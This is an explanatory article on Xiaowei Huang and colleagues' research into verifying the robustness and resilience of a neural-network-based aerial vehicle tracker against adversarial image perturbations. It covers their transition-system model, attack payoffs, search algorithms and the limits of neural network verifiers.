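# Xiaowei Huang and colleagues on verifying robot state estimation that relies on neural networks

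## The tracking system, and why checking its neural networks alone is not enough

State estimation means inferring a system's current state, such as its position and velocity, from noisy observations over time. Robots need good estimates of where they are and where the things around them are heading to plan their next move. In many newer systems the observations come from neural networks that process camera images, and researchers call the combination a learning-enabled state estimation system. A small change to an image, often too small for a person to notice, can make a neural network give a wrong output. Between 2020 and 2024, Xiaowei Huang, a computer scientist at the University of Liverpool, and a changing group of colleagues studied whether a robot fails when someone fools a network in its perception. Their main example was a tracker that follows vehicles in video shot from the air.

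### What a proof about a single network covers

Researchers call such a change an adversarial perturbation, and the altered image an adversarial example. Despite the name, these can arise without an attacker. In *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks*, Huang, Kroening and colleagues (2018) define an adversarial example as an altered image close to one that the network classifies correctly, where a person would give both images the same label but the network does not.

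Verification tries to prove that no such image exists near a given one. The usual property starts from one input $x$ and one distance $d$:

$$\text{for every } \hat{x} \text{ with } \|\hat{x}-x\|_p \le d: \quad \text{label}(\hat{x}) = \text{label}(x)$$

The norm $\|\cdot\|_p$ measures how far apart two images are, for instance by the largest change to any single pixel. The survey's term for this property is local robustness. Testing samples cannot establish it, because even if each pixel of a 28 by 28 grey-scale image may change by at most one grey level, there are up to $3^{784}$ variants, a number with 375 digits.

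Xiaowei Huang had worked on this problem before he studied the tracker. In *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2016, presented at a verification conference in 2017), Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues divided the region around an image into finite steps and searched them exhaustively, layer by layer through the network. The method is guaranteed to find a misclassification if one exists for the chosen region and kinds of change, provided the steps are fine enough that no change of class between neighbouring points is missed.

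One of their own examples shows why that proviso matters. They took a small network that sorts points into those above and those below a curve, and checked nine grid points around one input. All nine got the same label, although the region also contained points with the other label. They found a change of class only when they repeated the search in the first hidden layer. On a network for handwritten digits, they could declare some images safe through every layer, but in those runs the tool varied at most 40 of the first layer's 21,632 dimensions.

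The field has advanced a lot since then, but Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, still describe neural network verification as an open problem. One of their benchmarks draws on networks trained specifically to be provable. The best of these for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and a shift of 2/255 in each pixel value labels 83.54% of the test images correctly. A leading verifier could prove that the correct label stays the same under that shift for 66.04% of the images, and it reached its 1,000-second time limit on another 6.58%.

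Even if verifiers had no such trouble, a proof would settle only what one network does with one image, for changes up to one size. For a tracker, this means establishing whether someone could make the network miss a certain car in a certain frame. That result doesn't determine where the tracker will place the car ten frames later, which depends on which other cars are nearby, how the tracker chooses among them, and how much weight it gives to the one it chooses.

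### From aerial video to detections

The tracker's detector comes from Zhou and Maskell (2019), *Detecting and Tracking Small Moving Objects in Wide Area Motion Imagery (WAMI)*. Wide area motion imagery is video from high-flying cameras that cover a large area at once. Zhou and Maskell passed their detections to a filter that follows many vehicles together. Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Reliability Validation of Learning Enabled Vehicle Tracking*, kept the detector but replaced the filter with a simpler one that follows one vehicle.

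Both teams used the WPAFB (Wright-Patterson Air Force Base) 2009 dataset. It has 1,025 frames at 1.25 frames per second, a little under 14 minutes of video, and each frame combines images from six sensors into one view of about 35 square kilometres. Annotators marked every vehicle and its path by hand. At the resolution the teams chose, 12,000 by 10,000 pixels, a vehicle takes up less than 10 by 10 pixels. Each pixel covers roughly half a metre, so a car doing 50 km/h moves about 20 pixels between frames, more than its own length. With so few pixels, and only shades of grey, it is hard to tell a car from a piece of roof by appearance, so the detector finds vehicles by their movement.

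The camera moves too, so the software first aligns the frames. It finds matching feature points in successive frames and computes the projective transformation that maps the earlier frames onto the current one. It then builds a picture of the static background from the last four or five aligned frames. (Sun and colleagues describe this picture as a median, but the formula they print is an average.) The software subtracts the background from the current frame, and any pixel that differs by more than a threshold may belong to a moving object. Zhou and Maskell set the threshold very low to avoid missing faint cars. This produces many false alarms, caused by imperfect alignment, changes in the light, and tall buildings and trees that seem to shift as the aircraft moves.

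A first neural network throws out most of these. It takes a window of 21 by 21 pixels, cut from the current frame and the three before it, and classifies it as containing a moving object or not. The earlier frames help because they show bare road before a passing car arrives. Three are enough because a moving car usually crosses a window of that size in fewer than four frames. Zhou and Maskell trained the network with windows centred within 6 pixels of a marked vehicle as positive examples and windows at least 15 pixels from any vehicle as negative ones.

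In heavy traffic, background subtraction tends to merge neighbouring cars into one blob or split one car into several. When a blob is larger than 20 by 20 pixels, or very close to another, a second network takes over. Its input is a 45 by 45 window, again with three earlier frames, and its output is a 15 by 15 grid of scores whose peaks mark the positions of individual vehicles.

The result for each frame is a set of detections, which are only the points where the networks report a vehicle. A detection doesn't identify the car, so a neighbouring car's detection looks the same as the tracked car's.

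### The Kalman filter and its gate

Turning these points into a track, the sequence of states estimated for one vehicle, is the job of a Kalman filter. The filter predicts a state, then corrects the prediction with a new observation, weighting each by its uncertainty. Here the state $s$ holds the vehicle's position and velocity, and a covariance matrix $P$ records how uncertain they are. The prediction for step $k$ is

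$$\hat{s}_k = F s_{k-1}, \qquad \hat{P}_k = F P_{k-1} F^{T} + Q$$

where $F$ moves the vehicle on at its present velocity and $Q$ adds uncertainty for any motion that this simple model misses. If an observation $z_k$ arrives, the update is

$$K_k = \hat{P}_k H^{T}\left(H \hat{P}_k H^{T} + R\right)^{-1}$$

$$s_k = \hat{s}_k + K_k\left(z_k - H\hat{s}_k\right), \qquad P_k = \left(I - K_k H\right)\hat{P}_k$$

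The matrix $H$ picks the position out of the state, $R$ is the uncertainty of the observation, and the gain $K_k$ sets how far the estimate moves towards the observation.

Suppose a one-dimensional filter predicts a position of 100 with variance 16, and the observation has variance 25, the value Sun and colleagues use (a standard deviation of 5 pixels). The gain is 16/(16 + 25), or 0.39. An observation at 110 moves the estimate to 103.9. If the filter instead receives a wrong observation at 90, the estimate moves to 96.1, so an error of 20 in the observation changes the estimate by only 7.8. With no observation, the estimate stays at 100.

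The variance falls from 16 to about 9.8 after the observation at 110, and to the same figure after the wrong one at 90, because the formula for $P_k$ does not contain $z_k$. The filter's estimated uncertainty is therefore the same whether the detection is right or wrong. Only a missing detection changes this result, since the variance then stays at 16 and grows with the next prediction.

Before any update the tracker has to choose its observation. It takes the detection nearest to the predicted position and accepts it only inside a gate, a limit on distance that scales with the current uncertainty. Sun and colleagues set the gate at two standard deviations. In the example the combined variance is 41, so the filter accepts a detection up to 12.8 away from 100. Now suppose that each prediction adds 9 to the variance and that two frames pass without a detection. The variance climbs to 34 and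 the gate widens to 15.4. Another car 14 away, out of range at the start, has become a candidate. (If the uncertainty passes a preset limit, the tracker stops.)

The filter can reduce the effects of the networks' mistakes, but it can also make them worse. It gives less weight to a single bad observation and rejects distant ones. But when detections are missing, it searches a wider area, which in traffic contains other cars.

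### Attacking the networks and following the track

Sun and colleagues tested which of these happens in practice by connecting the tracker to DeepConcolic, their tool for generating neural network test inputs. The tool adapts a coverage criterion used in certifying safety-critical software, which measures how thoroughly tests exercise a program's logic. In this study, it altered the images so that the networks failed to detect vehicles. The team sampled tracks of up to 30 steps, began each attack between the 5th and 20th frames, and attacked one to four frames in a row. They chose consecutive frames because they had found the tracker more sensitive to several misses in a row.

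When an attack suppressed detections, some tracks began following the wrong object. Others strayed for a while and then returned to the original track, although the network had failed in the same way. Timing also mattered. On one track, an attack on frames 5 and 6 did more damage than an attack on frames 11 and 12. Sun and colleagues do not trace the cause. Possible causes include the traffic around the car at those moments and the filter's larger uncertainty early in a track.

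In the oddest result, attacking frames 9 and 10 of one track pushed the estimate further from the original than attacking frames 9, 10 and 11. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the components other than the networks. The gate could produce this effect if the detection that disappears in frame 11 is the one that would have pulled the track onto the wrong car. Counting the networks' errors would not have predicted this result, because the attack on more frames did less harm to the system.

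The study shows individual tracks but does not report how many attacks misled the tracker or how many it withstood, so it cannot support a claim that the tracker is mostly safe or mostly unsafe. The examples are enough to show that a fooled network sometimes misleads the tracker and sometimes does not, and that analyzing the network alone cannot distinguish the two cases. Sun and colleagues also acknowledge that testing can find failures but cannot guarantee that none remain.

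### The papers and their authors

The later papers aim to provide that guarantee. The testing study appeared at ICRA, a robotics conference, in 2020, with Youcheng Sun and Yifan Zhou as equal first authors, followed by Simon Maskell, James Sharp and Xiaowei Huang. Later that year, Wei Huang joined the same five as first author, with Xiaowei Huang last, on *Practical Verification of Neural Network Enabled State Estimation System for Robotics* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2020), for IROS, another robotics conference. They describe this work as the first study of verification for systems of this kind. It deals only with robustness, roughly how much disturbance the tracker can take before its track strays too far.

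A longer preprint, *Formal Verification of Robustness and Resilience of Learning-Enabled State Estimation Systems* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2020), went online on 16 October 2020, eight days before IROS opened. It added resilience, the ability to get back to the original track, and its author list grew to include Alec Banks and Jie Meng. The group revised the preprint three times, the last on 29 March 2024, the day the journal *Neurocomputing* accepted the paper. The published version, which has the same title (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), lists Gaojie Jin and Fan Zhang as authors but no longer includes Banks, Sharp and Maskell.

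The UK Ministry of Defence partly funded the ICRA study, and Sharp worked at the ministry's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. The journal paper acknowledges support from the laboratory's projects on test coverage for AI, two projects of the UK's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, and a Chinese national research programme.

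## Modelling the tracker and stating what it must withstand

A guarantee against every attack requires a definition of an attack. As in the testing study by Sun and colleagues, the attacker alters the images to make the networks miss real vehicles. Huang and colleagues call the size of the image change needed to hide a detection the payoff, although a larger payoff is worse for the attacker, who wants to go unnoticed. They included that condition in the question they posed in their first conference paper.

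The attacker also knows the filter's parameters, the matrices $F$, $H$, $Q$ and $R$, and so can work out where the filter will search for the car next and how wide its gate will be. This is a cautious assumption, because a real attacker would probably know less.

### Errors the attacker may not cause

Networks can also detect a vehicle where there is none, or put a real vehicle in the wrong place. Huang and colleagues leave out both failures because, they say, the tracker already guards against them. They argue that the filter and its nearest-detection rule deal with false alarms in most cases. Background subtraction passes only moving objects to the networks, which limits the possible wrong observations to a finite set.

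The first argument works for stray false alarms, because most of them fall outside the gate or lie further from the prediction than the real car does. But an attacker would choose where to place a false detection. The filter in the earlier example predicts a position of 100 and accepts detections up to 12.8 away. If an attacker could shift the car's detection to 112, the filter would accept it and move its estimate to 104.7, and the attacker could try the same again in the next frame. No detection would be missing, so the filter's uncertainty would not grow. Background subtraction works from the same video, so someone who can rewrite the video could presumably fool it too.

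The analysis therefore covers only missed detections, not decoys or small shifts that drag a track away. This makes the problem much easier to search. A frame contains a limited number of detections, so hiding some of them can lead to only a limited number of new filter estimates, whereas shifting a detection by an arbitrary amount would allow infinitely many.

### One transition for each detection

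A labelled transition system is a model made of states and the possible steps between them, which a verification algorithm can search. *NeuroSymbolic Robustness Analysis for Discrete Systems with Respect to Transition Deviations* (2026) gives the ordinary form: a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, an initial state, and a relation that lists which action leads from which state to which. Huang and colleagues adapt the idea to the tracker with the tuple

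$$M = (Q,\ q_0,\ kf,\ L,\ \pi,\ \beta)$$

Here $Q$ is the set of states (not the filter's noise matrix, also written $Q$), $q_0$ is the initial state, $kf$ represents the transitions and $L$ the labels. The model adds $\pi$, which assigns payoffs, and $\beta$, which partially orders the transitions. It is called a {PO}²-LTS because "payoff" and "partial order" both shorten to PO.

A state consists of the filter's estimate and its covariance. The model needs both because the filter can respond differently to the same detections when the estimate is the same but the covariance differs. A transition is one round of the filter's prediction and correction. Each candidate detection in the next frame gives one transition, to the state the filter would reach if it took that detection. If no detection remains, a single transition leads to the uncorrected prediction.

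The payoff on a transition is the cost of hiding the detection that the transition uses. It is thus the cost of blocking that step, and taking the step may cost nothing at all. The order follows from the tracker's rule of choosing the nearest detection. One transition comes before another if its detection lies nearer to the predicted position, because the attacker must then hide the nearer detection to make the tracker take the farther one. The combined payoff of a step adds up everything that has to disappear:

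$$\varphi(\rho_{k-1},\rho_k) = \sum_{(\rho_{k-1},\rho') \,\prec\, (\rho_{k-1},\rho_k)} \pi(\rho_{k-1},\rho')$$

where $\rho_k$ is the state at step $k$ and $\prec$ means "comes before".

Suppose a frame contains three candidate detections. A is nearest to the prediction and takes 3 units of effort to hide, B is next nearest and takes 4, and C is farthest and takes 6.

| Detection the tracker takes | Detections to hide | Combined payoff |
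|---|---|---|
| A | none | 0 |
| B | A | 3 |
| C | A and B | 3 + 4 = 7 |
| none | A, B and C | 3 + 4 + 6 = 13 |

C's cost of 6 matters only when the attacker wants to leave the tracker with no detection, not when the attacker wants it to take C. Each of the four outcomes is a different state, with its own prediction for the next frame and its own ranking of the detections there.

The sum adds up the sizes of the individual changes, which can differ from the size of the total change to the image. If size is measured by Euclidean distance and the altered windows for A and B do not overlap, changing both alters the image by $\sqrt{3^2+4^2} = 5$, while the sum is 7.

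In one real scene, Huang and colleagues hid the three nearest detections with a payoff of 10.47. Hiding a fourth almost doubled the payoff, to 20.58, and sent the tracker to a more distant car. The deviation grew far less than the payoff because that car still had to lie within the gate.

### Robustness as the price of the cheapest successful attack

The model supplies the possible tracks, and the properties define which of them count as failures. The original track is $\rho$, an attacked track is $\tilde{\rho}$, and $\text{dist}(\rho_k, \tilde{\rho}_k)$ is the straight-line distance between them at step $k$. The original track is the tracker's output on the untouched video, not the path that annotators marked by hand, so a tracker that was already following the wrong car could pass these tests by continuing to follow it.

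The definition of robustness, the tracker's tolerance for disturbed input, uses two sums. The total deviation from the start to the last step $e$, and the total cost of an attack between steps $l$ and $u$, are

$$\text{dist}_{0,e}(\rho,\tilde{\rho}) = \sum_{k=0}^{e} \text{dist}(\rho_k,\tilde{\rho}_k), \qquad \varphi_{l,u}(\tilde{\rho}) = \sum_{k=l+1}^{u} \varphi(\tilde{\rho}_{k-1},\tilde{\rho}_k)$$

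and the robustness problem is

$$\min_{\tilde{\rho}}\ \varphi_{l,u}(\tilde{\rho}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{dist}_{0,e}(\rho,\tilde{\rho}) > \epsilon_{\text{robustness}}$$

In words: among all attacked tracks whose total deviation exceeds the tolerance $\epsilon_{\text{robustness}}$, find the one that costs the attacker least.

Sun and colleagues had instead fixed a limit on the change to the image sequence and called the tracker reliable if no attack within that limit could push the two tracks too far apart. Finding the successful attack that changes the images least shows whether the tracker is reliable at any given limit, except that the two approaches add up the image changes differently.

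They had also listed several ways to measure how far apart two tracks are: the sum of the distances, their mean, the largest distance, or the number of steps on which the distance exceeds a limit. The later definition uses the sum, and this choice affects which tracks fail. An attacked track that runs 7 pixels to one side for 20 steps has a total deviation of 140, while one that jumps 100 pixels away for a single step and is otherwise perfect has a total of 100. Under the main experiment's tolerance of 120, only the first track fails.

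Solving the problem gives a number, which still has to become a verdict. Huang and colleagues compare it with a threshold $\theta$ that somebody has set in advance, and the property holds if

$$sol_{opt}(M,\phi) > \theta$$

where $\phi$ stands for the optimisation problem. If the cheapest attack that leads the tracker too far astray costs 7, the tracker is robust for a threshold of 5 and not for a threshold of 8. The verdict applies to one original track, attacked during one stretch of frames.

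Whether a system counts as robust therefore depends on two values that people choose. The tolerance $\epsilon$ sets how much error counts as failure, and $\theta$ sets how strong an attack the system must withstand. Huang and colleagues leave the tolerances to the system's users and suggest basing them on reference data from practical scenarios. Their tolerance of 120 is an average of 6 pixels per step, or about 3 metres on the ground. A robot could accept a larger error if it only needs to know which street a car is on, but not if it needs to know the lane. Huang and colleagues take $\theta$ as given, but setting it sensibly requires some idea of how much a real attacker could change the images before anyone noticed.

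### Resilience as the deviation from which the track does not return

Resilience concerns recovery: how large a deviation the system can suffer and still return to the original track by the end. The definition uses the largest distance between the tracks,

$$\text{dist}^{\max} = \max_{t \in [l..u]} \text{dist}(\rho_t,\tilde{\rho}_t)$$

and the problem is

$$\min_{\tilde{\rho}}\ \text{dist}^{\max} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{dist}(\rho_e,\tilde{\rho}_e) > \epsilon_{\text{resilience}}$$

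The condition selects the attacked tracks that are still too far from the original track at the last step, and the minimum is the smallest of their maximum deviations. The same decision rule applies, but the threshold is now a distance. In the main experiment the tolerance for the final step is 1, so an attacked track has recovered if it ends within about a pixel of the original.

The resilience problem no longer accounts for the attacker's effort. Two attacks that cause the same deviation count equally even if one takes more effort, so a resilience verdict doesn't show how hard the system is to attack.

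The formula and the experiments also use different steps to find the maximum deviation. The formula covers only the steps from $l$ to $u$, while the attack is under way. In the experiments, however, Huang and colleagues report several tracks whose largest deviation equals their deviation at the last step, long after the attack, so they must have searched the whole track. Suppose an attack puts a track 10 pixels off, and the filter then follows the wrong car until it is 200 pixels away. The formula gives a maximum of 10, while a search of the whole track gives 200. If this were the only track that failed to return, the whole-track search would make the tracker count as resilient for any threshold below 200, even though an error of 10 pixels during the attack was enough to lose the car.

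The time allowed for recovery is also implicit. In the experiments, tracks run from step 0 to step 19. Attacks begin between steps 4 and 12 and last up to four steps. An early attack can leave 14 steps for recovery, about 11 seconds of video, while the latest leaves 3, or 2.4 seconds. The same tracker may therefore pass or fail depending on when the attack begins.

Ban Kirigin, Comer and colleagues (2024), in *Technical Report*, make the recovery time explicit. Their systems must reach a goal within $a + b$ units of time despite up to $n$ disruptions, all of which fall within the first $a$ units, so that at least $b$ units remain for recovery. In their running example, a researcher has to reach a conference although flights may be delayed or cancelled. The researcher may choose a new route after each disruption, and Ban Kirigin and colleagues use this replanning to distinguish resilience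 from robustness. The Kalman filter does not replan. When it returns to the right car, it does so by applying the same two rules as before. Ban Kirigin and colleagues also count the tracker's definition among formalisations tailored to one application and hard to adapt to others. Huang and colleagues do allow recovery to be defined instead as reaching any acceptable track, not necessarily the original one.

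### A track that drifts and a track that comes back

Huang and colleagues use two attacked tracks to show that robustness and resilience differ. They call the first robust but not resilient, because its deviation stays below a fixed limit at every step but grows over time and is still growing at the end. They call the second resilient but not robust, because it exceeds the limit, with its largest deviation at step 9, and then returns to the original track.

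The limit in this comparison applies to each step, whereas the formal definition of robustness adds up the deviations over all steps. Huang and colleagues call the per-step limit an enhanced threshold, but it is stricter only if it is low enough. Over 20 steps, a limit of 6 pixels per step keeps the total within 120, but a limit of 10 allows a total of 200, so a track could satisfy it and still fail the formal test. The labels also describe single tracks, while the formal properties depend on the worst case among all attacked tracks. The pair still shows that a track can stay within the limit at every step without returning at the end, or return at the end after a large error.

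### The same words in software engineering

Engineers who certify critical software already use both words, with somewhat different meanings. SEBoK's *Robustness (glossary)*, part of an online guide to systems engineering, includes the standard definition of robustness as the degree to which a system can function correctly despite invalid inputs or stressful environmental conditions. An adversarial image is an unusual invalid input because it has the right dimensions and legal pixel values, so an ordinary input check would let it through.

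Huang and colleagues found no entry for resilience in the standard vocabulary, so they used a definition from a 2017 paper by Murray and colleagues, which requires software to withstand the failure of a critical component and recover in good time. In the model of the tracker, however, the components always work as designed and only the images change. Huang and colleagues leave broken neurons and corrupted filter matrices to future work.

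Some engineering definitions of resilience cover more than component failure. Curtis, in *How Do You Measure Software Resilience?*, also counts unexpected inputs and malicious attacks, so his definition includes the tracker's case. Brtis, Cureton and colleagues, in *System Resilience*, say the term entered systems engineering around 2006 and note that definitions have multiplied since. A draft international standard, ISO/IEC's *Systems and software engineering — Systems resilience concepts* (2024), describes resilience broadly as the capability to avoid, withstand and recover from adversity, and the finished standard came out in June 2026. Under that description, much of what Huang and colleagues call robustness would be part of resilience. They accept this and separate the two only to keep the discussion simple. Anyone using their results in a safety case would have to restate what each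 word means.

### Do the two notions coincide for a single network?

Huang and colleagues also apply their definitions to a system that consists of one feedforward network, such as NVIDIA's DAVE-2, which turns a camera image directly into a steering command. Because such a system has only one time step, they conclude that its robustness and resilience are the same.

Half of the argument holds. When $l = 0$, $u = e = 1$ and there is no deviation at the start, the total deviation and the final deviation both equal the deviation at step 1, so the two constraints are the same if their tolerances are equal.

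The objectives differ, because robustness minimises $\varphi_{0,1}$, the change to the input, while resilience minimises $\text{dist}(\rho_1,\tilde{\rho}_1)$, the change in the output. Huang and colleagues set these equal, on the condition that adversarial perturbation is the only source of uncertainty. That condition means the output change comes from the perturbation, but it doesn't determine how large the change is. A barely visible change to the image might turn the steering wheel by a hundredth of a degree or by twenty degrees, and adversarial examples are a concern because the larger turn is possible. The equivalence therefore needs the further assumption that the input and output changes are equal, which networks in general do not satisfy.

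Without that assumption, robustness is a familiar quantity, the smallest image change that moves the output by more than the tolerance. Resilience is the smallest output deviation that exceeds the tolerance. If the output varies continuously and some attack can exceed the tolerance, that deviation is essentially the tolerance itself, whichever network is under study. The definition of resilience is therefore not useful for a system that has no time to recover.

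Huang and colleagues find their conclusion counterintuitive and attribute this to treating the network as a black box that decides in an instant. They suggest treating its layers as time steps instead, since a feedforward network also works in sequence from input to output. Robustness would then require that the whole sequence does not diverge, while resilience would require only that the hidden representation within a certain layer does not diverge. They don't define this formally, which would require a way to add up deviations across layers of different sizes and scales, and a reason for choosing one layer as the point by which the network should have recovered. Recurrent networks and reinforcement learning systems, which they also mention, avoid the second difficulty because they already run over time.

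## Searching every attacked track and reading the result

A short attack among a few cars can produce only a limited number of attacked tracks. Huang and colleagues therefore list them all, run each one to its end, and look for the failure that takes the smallest attack.

### Growing the tree of tracks

Their first algorithm runs the tracker on the untouched video to get the original track, then builds a tree whose root is the state just before the attack. For each attacked frame, it goes through every leaf of the tree and lists the detections near the predicted position. It adds a new state for each detection and another for the case where the attacker hides them all, then records the combined payoff of each step.

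The branching stops after the last attacked frame. The tracker then follows its usual rule on clean images, so each track has only one continuation. The algorithm still has to run every track to the last step, because a track that is slightly off after the attack may return to the right car or follow another one out of the scene.

Huang and colleagues say that a recursive search would take time of order $2^n$ for a tree of depth $n$, and that their breadth-first search takes time proportional to the number of nodes, $V$. Their search saves time by computing shared initial steps only once. For example, three outcomes in each of three attacked frames give 27 tracks. Computing each track from the root takes 81 filter steps, while searching the tree takes 3 + 9 + 27 = 39.

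But $V$ grows exponentially with the length of the attack, and so does the search time, even though it is linear in the size of the tree. With $b$ outcomes per frame, $m$ attacked frames give $b^m$ tracks. In the main example, three attacked frames give 17 tracks, or about 2.6 outcomes per frame. At that rate, ten attacked frames would give about 12,600 tracks, and twenty would give about 160 million. The experiments use attacks of at most four steps, and Huang and colleagues attribute the method's success on the tracker to running it offline.

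### Separating failures from survivors

The second algorithm checks whether each track's deviation exceeds the tolerance, using the total deviation for robustness and the deviation at the last step for resilience. Tracks that exceed the tolerance are failures. The optimum is the smallest objective value among these failures, which is the lowest combined payoff for robustness or the smallest maximum deviation for resilience.

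The algorithm also returns a representative track, which is the surviving track whose objective value is closest to the optimum from below. It therefore shows the most that the system withstood before the first failure.

The printed pseudocode has two errors. It adds tracks to the sets of failures and survivors with an intersection sign instead of a union sign, which would leave both sets empty. It also starts the optimum at 0 instead of infinity. If no track failed, the optimum would remain 0, and the test against the threshold $\theta$ would reject a tracker that had withstood every attack. The published results agree with the corrected pseudocode.

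### Seventeen tracks from one attack

In the main example the attacker may interfere at steps 6, 7 and 8. The tolerances are 120 pixels for the total deviation and 1 pixel for the last step. The 17 possible tracks include the original, number 12, which costs nothing. Eight of the others are enough to show the pattern:

| Track | Combined payoff | Total deviation | Largest deviation | Final deviation | Result |
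|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.10 | 24.75 | 14.53 | 0.01 | passes both |
| 11 | 6.81 | 530.24 | 53.65 | 53.65 | fails both |
| 9 | 9.91 | 115.58 | 26.05 | 0.06 | passes both |
| 6 | 12.56 | 138.37 | 29.91 | 0.06 | fails robustness only |
| 15 | 12.61 | 5,462.11 | 936.97 | 936.97 | fails both |
| 3 | 12.63 | 7.23 | 4.42 | 0.01 | passes both |
| 2 | 19.44 | 103.17 | 26.62 | 0.07 | passes both |
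| 5 | 20.01 | 138.59 | 30.51 | 0.06 | fails robustness only |

Eight of the 17 tracks exceed the robustness tolerance. Of these, track 11 requires the least effort from the attacker, so the robustness optimum is 6.81. Track 10 is the representative, at 3.10. Huang and colleagues conclude that the total deviation stays below 120 if the attacker's effort is no more than 3.10. In fact, this bound holds for any effort below 6.81. None of the tracks requires an effort between 3.10 and 6.81, so with less than 6.81 the attacker can only produce track 10 or leave the original track unchanged.

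The smallest maximum deviation among the six resilience failures is 53.65, shared by tracks 1 and 11. The representative is track 5, at 30.51. Huang and colleagues suggest that a defender who keeps the deviation at or below 30.51 can count on recovery. This would be hard to apply during an attack, because the deviation is measured from the original track, which the tracker is no longer producing.

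Tracks 5 and 6 exceed the robustness tolerance for total deviation from the original track but still end within a tenth of a pixel of it. No track stays within the tolerance and fails to return to the original.

A larger disturbance does not reliably cause a larger deviation. The disturbance on track 2 is almost three times as large as on track 11, yet track 2 stays within tolerance. Huang and colleagues point to tracks 9, 15 and 16 as a sign that the deviation rises sharply once the disturbance exceeds what the system can endure, but track 3 doesn't fit. Its disturbance is 0.02 larger than track 15's, and it has the smallest total deviation of any attacked track. The disturbance on track 9 is also exactly the sum of those on tracks 10 and 11, which suggests that track 9 combines their two attacks. If so, adding the smaller attack to the harmful one cut the total deviation from 530 to 116.

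### Could a cheaper attack exist?

Every payoff in the table comes from a tool that searches for adversarial examples. Huang and colleagues use two, DeepFool and DeepConcolic, and mention DeepFool when they explain the payoffs in this example.

The method that Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) describe in *DeepFool* treats the network's score as a flat slope around the current image. If $f(x)$ is positive for "vehicle" and negative for "no vehicle", the shortest step to the point where that slope reaches zero is

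$$r = -\frac{f(x)}{\|\nabla f(x)\|_2^2}\,\nabla f(x)$$

With a score of 10 and a slope of 2 per unit of change, the step has length 5. The real score curves, so DeepFool recomputes the slope at the new image and steps again until the label changes. On a 2015 laptop, this took between 50 milliseconds and 1.1 seconds per image for small networks, which is fast enough to run for every branch of a small tree. But the smallest change may lie in a direction that the slope at the starting image did not indicate. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledge that their greedy method may miss it, although they believe the method comes close.

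DeepConcolic, the tool from *Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks* (2018), alternates ordinary runs of the network with symbolic analysis. The version in *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (2018) encodes a fragment of the network as a linear programme and solves for a new input as close as possible to the current one. The payoff is then the distance to the nearest misclassified input in the resulting test suite, and a nearer one may exist outside the suite. DeepConcolic and DeepFool may also measure distance differently. The extension of DeepConcolic in *Abstraction and Symbolic Execution of Deep Neural Networks with Bayesian Approximation* (2021) uses the largest change to any one pixel value, whereas DeepFool uses Euclidean distance by default, so payoffs from the two tools should not be added together.

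This weakens the guarantee only when the tracker is found to be robust. With $\theta$ at 8, track 11 shows that the tracker is not robust, because the tool has found changes that hide the detections. With $\theta$ at 6.7, the claim that "no attacker can succeed with less cost than θ" depends on the tool having found the smallest changes. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a better attack algorithm could alter the verification result, and they list the payoffs among the method's uncertainties. In response, they chose two popular and powerful tools, which makes a large error less likely but does not rule out attacks that need smaller changes.

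The error may well be small. Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, compared a pool of seven heuristic attacks with exact answers on small image classifiers. On average, the pool overestimated the smallest change by between 2.04% and 4.65%. An error of that size would lower the change needed for track 11 from 6.81 to between about 6.5 and 6.7. A single tool may do worse than a pool of seven, and the average may not hold for one car in one frame. But the next easiest failure needs a change of 11.65, so the tool would have to overestimate it by more than 70% for the true value to be below 6.81. The resilience optimum is unaffected because it does not use payoffs.

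### Proven bounds from a network verifier

A network verifier could supply the missing proof. For each detection, it would try to prove that no change up to a given size hides the vehicle. The largest size for which it succeeds is a lower bound on the payoff. Running the same search with these lower bounds would give a minimum total for any successful attack, provided that payoffs add as the model assumes. If that total were 6.0, the tracker would be proven robust for thresholds below 6.0 and shown not to be robust from 6.81 upwards, with thresholds in between undecided.

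The idea predates the tracker studies. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) warned that heuristic attacks alone give no guarantee, and presented a verifier that could determine the exact accuracy of handwritten-digit classifiers under attack.

Verifiers have become much stronger since then. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report a contest with 8 teams and 25 benchmarks. The 2026 contest had 30 benchmarks, with networks of up to 138 million parameters. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main division, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. Ladner and colleagues list one incorrect result for it. Vibecheck, which a team at Stony Brook University wrote in two months with the AI programming tool Claude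 Code, came second with 3,108.

The tracker's networks are small by these standards. The one that decides whether a window contains a moving object takes 21 × 21 × 4 = 1,764 numbers as input, compared with 3,072 for the CIFAR photographs in the contest. One of the benchmarks also tests nearly the right property. For a reduced version of the object detector YOLO, a verifier has to prove that at least one of the detector's boxes still finds the object after any allowed change to the image.

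The distances are a bigger obstacle. Huang and colleagues do not state the scale of their pixel values, which is needed to choose a sensible $\theta$. If the values run from 0 to 1, a Euclidean change of 6.81 spread evenly over one such window is about 0.16 per value, or 41 grey levels out of 255. The contest's photograph benchmarks mostly allow one or two grey levels. Larger allowances are difficult even for networks trained to be provable. At 8 levels, the best CIFAR-10 network in the 2026 contest classified 57.19% of test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove 35.49%. If the pixel values run from 0 to 255, a change of 6.81 is less than a fifth of a grey level per value, and proofs should be much easier.

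Ladner and colleagues note that many verification algorithms assume exact arithmetic, while the network runs with rounding, so a verifier's answer can change for inputs very close to the boundary. They hope to eventually require each tool to produce a proof whenever it reports that no counterexample exists.

### Changes that appear in more than one input

Lower bounds on single payoffs would not show whether the payoffs add. Each network input stacks the current frame with the three before it, so a pixel changed in frame 6 can also appear in the inputs for steps 7, 8 and 9. For windows 21 pixels wide that follow a car, the overlap between successive windows depends on the car's speed. At 50 km/h the car moves about 20 pixels between frames, so the windows hardly overlap. At 20 km/h it moves about 8 pixels, and they share more than half their width.

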